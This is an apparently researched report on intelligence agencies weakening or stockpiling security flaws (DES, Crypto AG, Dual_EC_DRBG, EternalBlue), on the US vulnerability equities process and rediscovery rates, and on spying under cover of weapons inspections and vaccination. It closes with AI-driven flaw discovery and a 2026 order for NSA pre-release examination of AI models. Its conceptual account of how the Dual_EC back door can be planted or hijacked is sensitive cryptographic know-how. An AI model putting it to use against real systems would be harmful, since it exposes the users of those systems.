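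IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but outsiders published it only around 1990. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because, Coppersmith wrote, publication would have weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed" in cryptography. American banks therefore got a cipher that resisted the attack without being told how the attack worked, which suited the NSA's tasks of both protecting and breaking codes.

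The length of the key is harder to defend. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities, and each bit removed halves the work of trying them all. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Johnson, the agency's own historian, wrote in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that it and IBM compromised on 56. A 48-bit key would have been 256 times quicker to search than a 56-bit one. The NSA most likely wanted the shorter key because it hoped to break the cipher itself.

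Experts disagreed about how long a 56-bit key would remain secure. At a workshop in 1976, the bureau's officials said that searching for a key with their existing machines would take 17,000 years, while one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

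An NSA official who helped evaluate DES told Route Fifty (*NSA reveals its secret*, 2011) that the cipher "had to be as good as advertised" because American banks would use it. He added that the evaluators had not expected it to be used for so long. For perhaps 15 years, DES protected the public against almost everyone except very rich attackers. But an attack that only a superpower can afford gets cheaper every year, and the government did not adopt a replacement until 2001.

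### Crypto AG

The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, gained their advantage by buying Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used secret histories from both agencies to show that they secretly controlled the company from 1970 and, with the NSA, weakened its machines. Friendly governments could buy secure models, while the rest got rigged ones.

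At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The United States used such messages to follow Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and to help Britain in the Falklands War. It also caught Libyan officials congratulating themselves on the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco.

The rigged machines posed little risk to Americans, whose own banks and government departments did not depend on them. The customers and their citizens bore the risk that another codebreaker would find the weakness and exploit it. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it, so the operation produced only indirect intelligence on the two most powerful rivals.

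Success also created a conflict between keeping the operation secret and warning people in danger. Crypto's customers included South American dictatorships, and American spies could follow their campaigns to assassinate opponents. Warning the victims might have revealed how the Americans knew. It is unclear from published sources how often anyone gave such a warning.

In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know he was selling rigged equipment. The BND soon decided that the risk of exposure was too great and sold its share to the CIA, which kept the operation going until 2018.

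### Dual_EC_DRBG

By the 2000s foreign officials increasingly used the same commercial encryption as everyone else, so weakening machines sold only to foreigners was no longer enough. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, approved four ways of generating random numbers. The NSA had developed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

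Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator repeats three steps:

1. It takes a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as random digits.
3. It multiplies P by s to get its next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept d. After seeing some output, that person can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and multiply each candidate by d. For the right candidate, d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P, which gives the generator's next secret number. That person can then predict all its later output. Anyone without d would have to do the practically impossible calculation.

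Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anyone had d, and nobody has published it since. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents Edward Snowden had leaked appeared to confirm an NSA back door, and NIST advised against using the method and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong, though circumstantial.

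An intruder can take over a back door of this kind by replacing Q with a value whose d they know. This weakens the back door's apparent safety advantage over an ordinary flaw, which is that someone who finds it still needs d to open it. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC in firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q in Juniper's code, which would have let them read the firewalls' encrypted traffic if they knew the d matching the new Q. Juniper, whose customers included US government departments, did not disclose the tampering until December 2015.

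### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA also found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Its program for exploiting the flaw, code-named EternalBlue, could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

The NSA told Microsoft because it had lost control of the program. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue, locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments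 blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers also used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which the White House later said had caused billions of dollars of damage.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so hospitals and companies that had not installed it share the blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been open to attack. The agency also had no reliable way to keep its secret. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

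### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The United States already had a secret procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Demands to explain it grew after the theft of the NSA's tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The White House responded in November 2017 by publishing the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter that favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

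The Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from ten departments and agencies: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice and the NSA through Defense. A White House official chairs the board, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The health department has no permanent seat, but agencies without one may join when a flaw concerns them.

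The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one working day.
3. Any member with a stake in the flaw has five working days to say so, and to accept or oppose the recommendation.
4. If members disagree, their specialists have seven working days to reach agreement or prepare options for the board.
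5. The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. An agency that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials in the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it every year.

The board considers four sets of criteria. The longest set, on defence, covers how widely people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. Another covers how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers and police, and whether they could get the same result another way. The other two sets cover the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The charter doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could both follow it and reach opposite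 decisions. A board can also compromise, for example by telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

The exemptions could be large. An agency need not submit a flaw to the normal process if an agreement with a foreign partner or a supplier forbids disclosure, or if the flaw concerns certain sensitive operations. The agency reports these cases to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

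The charter provides for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and in 2019 Congress passed a law requiring yearly figures. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. It does not publish how many it withholds. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure does not show how long the agency had used them first. It also does not show how dangerous the other 9 per cent were, because it counts every flaw equally, including any as serious as the one EternalBlue exploited.

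### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure one of the board's criteria, the chance that someone else will find the flaw. A second discovery can come soon after the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, went unnoticed for years before two teams reported it within days of each other.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied software flaws that had no fix when a private group of researchers found them. The group gave Ablon and Bogart rare access to its records. In *Taking Stock*, Harvard's Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to the developers of four widely used products.

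| | Private collection | Flaws reported to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 200 flaws with working exploits | 2,679 flaws, mostly rated high or critical |
| Products | Many, most of them closed-source | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone outside the group finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports it, usually before the repair |
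| Rate within about 90 days | 0.9% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Main estimate | 5.7% a year | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

The rates differ mainly because the researchers studied different flaws. The private group wanted flaws it could use and keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than people who intend to publish, and use different techniques to find them. Developers' records include many flaws that outsiders found with widely available software, often while competing for the same rewards. Some of those flaws may not be usable in an attack.

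Neither study measures how often rivals find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what the board most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics worry about this, while RAND counted only flaws that became public. The Harvard count also leaves out flaws found by criminals, who don't report them, and most rediscoveries after a repair. Herr and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably too low for flaws in general, but they decline to apply them to the NSA's stock. They had done so in a July 2017 version, which suggested that flaws the government kept secret and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of all previously unknown flaws that attackers used each year. They removed that calculation in October, when they also corrected the browser data, which had wrongly counted some automatic duplicates.

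RAND's yearly figure of 5.7 per cent may be low even for its own collection. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, which implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year if the rate was constant. Flaws the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which implies a loss of about half each year. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown said that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

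Small differences in the yearly rate matter because the risk accumulates. If others find a share r of flaws each year, the chance that they miss a particular flaw for t years is (1 − r)^t, so the chance that they find it in that time is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance within three years | Chance within seven years | Expected rediscoveries in three years, from a stock of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
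| 5.7% | 16% | 34% | about 3 |
| 15% | 39% | 68% | about 8 |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 17 or 18 |

If an agency holds 20 independent flaws for three years, there is a 97 per cent chance, even at the lowest rate, that somebody else will find at least one. The finder may be harmless, since a developer who discovers the flaw will repair it.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, which is false. A quarter of the flaws RAND studied lasted less than about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If the board could tell the two groups apart, it could disclose the first and keep the second. But Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last, though their sample may have been too small to show one.

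The formula also leaves out thefts like that of EternalBlue. If an agency has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a flaw to a thief, and r is 5.7 per cent, the chance that someone else has it within three years rises from 16 to 28 per cent. A thief may also take the agency's whole stock of flaws at once.

### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

Both studies used data from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person. By September 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had changed that. The company and the government first tried to restrict access to the model, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reported that experts soon realised other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar tools or would shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote that China might be closer to having a model like Mythos than many American policymakers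 hoped.

Such tools probably raise the rediscovery rate, r, a great deal for the flaws they can find. The flaws in RAND's collection were rarely rediscovered partly because few people had the skill to search in the same way, and a model can give that skill to thousands of users. People who run the same model on the same code will also tend to find the same flaws, so the rate might jump whenever a better model comes out. If an agency keeps a flaw for three years, and the yearly rate is 5.7 per cent for the first two and 50 per cent in the third, the chance of rediscovery over the whole period is 56 per cent. It would be 16 per cent if the rate had stayed at 5.7.

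No comparable study has yet measured the rediscovery rate with these tools in use, so 50 per cent is only an illustration. But it is fairly clear that the tools raise the rate, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A hostile party is more likely to find the same flaw, and so is a developer, who would repair it and make the agency's exploit useless. Before the new tools arrived, Trey Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate meant agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

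AI may also find too many flaws for the equities process to handle. The deadlines suit a board that considers a modest number of flaws, and ten agencies cannot debate thousands one by one. Developers face a similar problem, because reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in which government and industry would find and repair important flaws together. If the clearinghouse works, it could do more for the public than faster decisions by the board.

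### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, ran the equities process at the White House when it published the charter. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Such targets keep their software up to date, so known flaws won't work against them. Stuxnet's makers used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about.

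Supporters add that other states will keep using undisclosed flaws even if the United States stops. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and outside researchers believe that the Ministry of State Security can see the reports. Supporters also argue that if a government is going to break into some computers, exploiting existing flaws against a few targets does less harm than weakening a standard for everybody, as happened with Dual_EC.

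How much the public gains from disclosure depends partly on how many flaws remain. The security writer Dan Geer thinks they are scarce enough that the United States could buy most of them and have them fixed, while Bruce Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always contains more. If so, each disclosure helps only a little, because an attacker who loses one flaw can look for another. But this also weakens the case for hoarding, since an agency that discloses a flaw can look for another too. Ablon and Bogart think a few spare flaws for a particular product may be enough, and that many attacks, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public.

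A reasonable decision to keep a flaw secret can become a bad one if others become more likely to find it. Suppose a flaw produces intelligence worth 10 points a year, an attack using it would do the public 200 points of harm, and half of all finders are hostile. At an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, the expected harm is 5.7 points a year, so keeping the flaw secret makes sense. At 15 per cent, which is above the break-even rate of 10 per cent, the expected harm is 15 points a year, and the agency should disclose the flaw.

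The points are invented. In practice, the hardest part is deciding whose losses to count. The NSA knows what it learns from a flaw but cannot foresee a future attack on a hospital, and a hospital abroad may count for less or not at all. The case for keeping a flaw secret is therefore strongest when few people outside a hostile government use the affected equipment, provided the agency keeps the flaw briefly and guards it well. By contrast, the flaw behind EternalBlue was in almost every Windows computer in the world, and the NSA kept it secret for about five years.

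## Protective work used as cover for spying

The NSA needed nobody's permission to exploit a flaw in Windows. Many protective jobs do depend on permission. A weapons inspector has to get into factories and a vaccinator has to get into homes, and people let them in because they believe the stated reason for the visit. The argument against using such work as cover for spying has three premises:

1. Protecting people often requires access that somebody grants willingly.
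2. Agencies will be tempted to use that access secretly for something else.
3. If the secret comes out, the loss of trust costs more than the secret was worth.

American intelligence agencies reportedly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying in the 1990s, and the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan the same way in 2011. The evidence of harm is much stronger for Pakistan, where two economists measured it.

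### The cameras in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, took charge of the nuclear part. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with the rest. It borrowed experts and equipment from governments, above all the United States.

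UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by camera. At first inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures back almost at once. Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (1999) that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such messages travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them.

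The messages helped American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman, officials knowingly risked discrediting arms control because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely. They did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. One official said the United States did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating.

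UNSCOM's leaders did know about another eavesdropping operation, in which scanners picked up the short-range radios that Iraqis used while hiding things from inspectors. The US government confirmed this one in January 1999. The eavesdropping was hard to confine to weapons because the men who hid them also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* (1999) relayed a report that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan was convinced Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. Scott Ritter, a former American inspector, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the operation and no longer shared the results with UNSCOM, but Butler denied it.

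The hidden antennas are less certain than the scanners, because the evidence for them comes from Gellman's documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus thought the story could not be true, since Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found anything odd. But while an American official had flatly denied in January that the United States put its own agents on UN teams, government spokesmen declined to repeat the denial in March. Gellman also reported that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans seemed to be intercepting signals from the UN's headquarters there. GCHQ intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA for an explanation, apparently without getting one. The report of hidden antennas is probably right, but these details all come from the same article, so they don't confirm it independently.

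### How the inspections ended

UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing inspections. The newspaper reports began the following month, so the revelations did not drive UNSCOM out. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, the Arms Control Association linked the commission's end to Iraq's refusal to disarm and a widening split in the Security Council. According to *Time*, some American officials believed that Annan's staff had leaked the story to put an end to UNSCOM.

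But the reports made it harder to send inspectors back. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and now it had evidence. Early in 1999 the Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the reports were true.

At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were employed by the UN rather than lent by governments. Iraq kept them out until November 2002, a month after American agencies issued their mistaken estimate of its weapons. Iraq might well have refused inspectors even without the spying scandal, so nobody can say how much of the delay the eavesdropping caused.

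The inspections had been worth protecting. The Arms Control Association noted that by 1999 the IAEA had removed all the material it knew of in Iraq that could be used in a nuclear bomb, although UNSCOM still could not account for thousands of chemical warheads.

Iraq is also an awkward test of the first premise, because it admitted inspectors under sanctions and the threat of force. When Gellman asked whether spying on Iraq would damage arms control elsewhere, State Department spokesman James Rubin would not confirm any spying, but called Iraq unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. That is a reason to worry more about those arrangements, since a country that joined voluntarily can more easily refuse the next visit.

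### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) recounts how the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi. He hired health workers without telling them the real purpose or asking the health authorities for permission. In March 2011 the workers began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, then moved on to the rich suburb where the compound stood.

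A nurse reportedly got inside the compound, but it is unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. President Obama had no proof that bin Laden was there when he ordered the raid that killed him in May, so the ruse probably contributed little. The *Guardian* exposed the ruse on 11 July. Pakistan later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

Finding bin Laden was a protective task, not an attempt to gain an advantage over another state. But a mother who learns that a vaccinator may be a spy has reason to turn the vaccinator away, whatever the purpose of the spying. The argument about trust therefore applies to more than dual mandates.

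The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. After July 2011 they could point to a real vaccination campaign that spies had organised. A religious edict they issued in June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi.

### What happened to vaccination rates

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children born before and after the news broke, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They measured that support by the 2008 vote for a coalition whose supporters tended to sympathise with the Taliban. Most Pakistani parents who have a child vaccinated against polio do so within three months of the birth, so children born after July 2011 were fully exposed to the news, while those born before March 2011 were hardly exposed.

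For example, if vaccination fell by 1 percentage point in districts where the coalition was weak and by 7 where it was strong, the method would attribute the 6-point difference to the exposure and the propaganda that followed it. This is valid if vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of districts. Vaccination trends in the two groups showed no sign of diverging before July 2011, which supports this assumption.

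The data covered 18,795 children under about two years old. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw a record on the vaccination card, so the averages below are lower than the true rates. The declines are for a district whose Islamist vote was one standard deviation higher, a common measure of how much districts differ.

| First dose | Average share vaccinated | Decline per standard deviation of Islamist support | Decline relative to the average |
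|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points | 23% |

The journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), compares districts that are further apart in Islamist support. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to those at the 10th.

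The decline seems to have come from parents' distrust rather than a shortage of vaccinators. The government held about as many vaccination drives in strongly Islamist districts as elsewhere. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take sick children to qualified doctors. For the polio and diphtheria vaccines, the effect was about 3 points larger for girls, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise them.

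The study measures only differences between districts, so it can't show how far vaccination fell across Pakistan. It also can't fully separate the effect of the ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. The declines were larger where people distrusted the mainstream media and got their news from religious leaders and other informal sources, so propaganda probably caused much of the decline, though it was more believable because part of it was true.

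Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found about 0.8 more polio cases per district each year for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, enough to nearly double the average of 0.9. This result is weaker because they had figures for only four years and had to count all of 2011 as coming after the exposure. The study leaves out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban banned vaccination drives.

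Some trust returned fairly quickly. The effect was smaller for children born after the middle of 2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to enlist religious leaders and carry religious texts that supported vaccination.

### Attacks on health workers

According to Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, militants killed seventy health workers in a campaign of violence that began in July 2012, a year after the exposure. In a 2014 email to the *New York Times*, a CIA spokesperson said that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the bin Laden raid. The militants also had other motives. In June 2012 one Taliban commander banned vaccination in his area until the United States stopped its drone strikes.

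The attacks have continued. On 3 November 2026 gunmen killed two police officers on their way to guard vaccinators in north-western Pakistan, a day after suspected militants abducted four polio workers, according to ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026). Xinhua's *2 policemen killed in attack on polio vaccination team in SW Pakistan* (2026) reports that two other policemen were killed guarding a polio team in the south-west in September. ABC News reports that militants justify such attacks with the sterilisation story, which predates the CIA's ruse. Nobody has measured how many of the killings the ruse caused. Militants openly used it as an excuse, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for attacks fifteen years later.

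### The promise of 2014

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's fake vaccine campaign. They compared it to the agency's early infiltration of the Peace Corps, the American overseas volunteer programme, according to WGBH's *CIA Says It Will No Longer Use Vaccine Programs As Cover* (2014). Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign* notes that the White House took sixteen months to answer.

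The answer stated that in August 2013 the CIA's director, John Brennan, had forbidden any operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers. The agency would also not seek or exploit genetic material from such programmes. The rule applied worldwide and protected foreigners as well as Americans.

However, the policy was set by one agency's director, so a successor could cancel it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind other agencies, and it covers vaccination but not, for example, a malaria survey or a dental clinic. The government also kept it quiet for nine months, and it couldn't reassure parents who hadn't heard of it. The spokesperson's email said the CIA wanted to dispel a "canard" that militants used to justify attacks on vaccinators. The word means a false story, but the CIA had in fact used vaccination as cover for spying.

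### Why agencies take the risk

An agency may expect never to be caught, and sometimes it is right. The CIA secretly controlled Crypto AG for nearly fifty years. The public hears only about operations that are exposed, so the known cases probably exaggerate the average harm. But the risk of exposure grows with each operation, as it does with each secret flaw an agency stockpiles, and a single fake vaccination campaign makes people suspicious of all the real ones.

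Most of the harm from exposure also falls outside the agency's own country. Suppose an operation is worth 10 points to that country, and exposure would do 200 points of harm, only 20 of them to that country. If the agency counts all the harm, the operation is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. If it counts only the harm to its own country, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but officials who answered to American voters approved the ruse, and Pakistani children lost protection against polio.

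So the third premise is plausible but does not hold in every case. It is strongest when the secret is worth little and many strangers depend on the access, as in Abbottabad. An agency would have a much better justification if posing as a doctor were the only way to find a hidden bomb.

### Why inspectors still need secret intelligence

Cutting all contact between inspectors and intelligence agencies would protect trust, but inspectors would miss more, because on their own they mostly see what a government chooses to declare. Iran, for example, did not declare the uranium enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies discovered it, and its public exposure in 2009 forced Iran to accept inspections there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

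The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes material from third parties, including other governments, as a very small part of the information the agency uses. The critics writing in *Russia in Global Affairs* reply that such material was behind almost every decision in which the IAEA's governing board found a state in breach of its obligations. Both statements can be true, because a state that is cheating will rarely report it.

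The IAEA's longest test of such material began in 2005, when a member state's documents on Iran came to its notice. They ran to over a thousand pages and described tests of high explosives and work on fitting a new payload to a missile. The IAEA (2011) explained how it had checked them:

1. Inspectors met the state that supplied the documents several times, and asked about its forensic tests and underlying sources.
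2. They compared the documents with purchase, travel and financial records from more than ten other states.
3. They added evidence of their own, such as satellite images, published research and interviews with people involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.
4. They showed Iran some of the material and asked for an explanation. Iran confirmed certain names and places but dismissed the allegations in a 117-page reply, calling the documents forged.

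The IAEA judged the information to be "overall, credible". In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that this effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

These checks are sensible, but they don't prove that the information is true. A careful forger would also make the names and dates agree, and several governments may unknowingly be repeating one informant, as happened with Curveball's stories about Iraq. The IAEA (2009) admitted that it had "limited means" to verify such information independently. It also needs the supplier's permission to show material to the accused state. Iran complained that neither it nor the inspectors had seen the originals, in a rebuttal carried by Iran Watch as *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*.

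The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that Russian diplomats objected to what they called "intelligence-driven" inspections. A statement quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* called on the IAEA to disclose where outside information came from and defend it in open debate. Disclosure would be fairer to the accused, but many agencies would stop supplying information if doing so could expose their informants. LobeLog adds that there is no proof anyone fabricated the material on Iran.

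Physical samples are better evidence, because a laboratory can test them without relying on the government that gave the tip. In 2018 Israel's prime minister said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. UN Geneva (2025) reported that inspectors later found man-made uranium particles there and at two other undeclared sites. The particles showed that nuclear material had been present, but not what Iran had used it for.

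Giving inspectors a tip differs from hiding an antenna in their equipment because they can check the tip, and they still visit the site only to inspect it. But inspection reports go to many governments, including some that may be planning an attack. Inspectors can therefore lose access because of what others do, even if they have never spied for anyone. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA the month after Israel and the United States bombed the country in June 2025.

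### What AI inspections could borrow

Inspectors who check a rival's AI data centre could steal an even more valuable secret, the model itself. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspections that confirm compliance without giving inspectors the model, data or code. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices, and the readings could only be analysed confidentially. Several parties would have to approve any penalty.

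These are good answers to the problem of the Iraqi relays, but they may be hard to carry out. If Gellman's report is right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly took the relay stations apart and still missed the antennas, and a hidden circuit in a chip would be far harder to find. Baker and colleagues list ways of detecting such circuits among the problems researchers still have to solve. National agencies also need to keep their own spying separate from the inspections, because a country that found a monitoring device was copying its model would have good reason to expel every inspector.

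## Intelligence agencies as examiners of new AI models

American AI companies now let the government examine some of their models before release, and a spy agency has the main say over which ones. President Trump set this up in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. A company that hands over a model worries that the examiners might use what they see for another purpose, much as a country worries when it admits weapons inspectors. The company also has to deal with a government that buys its products, controls its exports and can label it a security risk.

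### The order step by step

Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following arrangement:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) devise a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The benchmark has a threshold, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the Pentagon.
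3. A developer can ask, while it is still building a model, whether the model will count.
4. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use apply to that access.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that critical infrastructure can strengthen its defences early.

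| Decision | Who makes it | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold lies | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | No |
| Whether a model is above it | The NSA's director | No |
| Whether the government gets early access | The developer | Yes |
| Who the trusted partners are | The developer and the government | Yes |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | The order requires no permission |

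The benchmark covers only the ability to attack computers. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although it might be more dangerous than a model above it.

The wording also lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no qualified outsider could then catch a mistake. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, makes a related complaint in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a customer or an insurer might.

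The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not set how much later the public may get it. The public's protection in the first month therefore depends on how the government uses what it learns. Suppose the government receives a model on day 0, the partners on day 30 and everyone else on day 60, and a software maker needs 45 days to repair a flaw that the model can find. If the NSA warns the maker on day 5, the maker finishes the repair ten days before attackers can use the model. If the maker first hears of the flaw from a trusted partner on day 35, attackers have 20 days to exploit it.

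An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. That helps a voluntary scheme, which needs willing companies, but a review that never delays a release leaves little time to act on a bad result.

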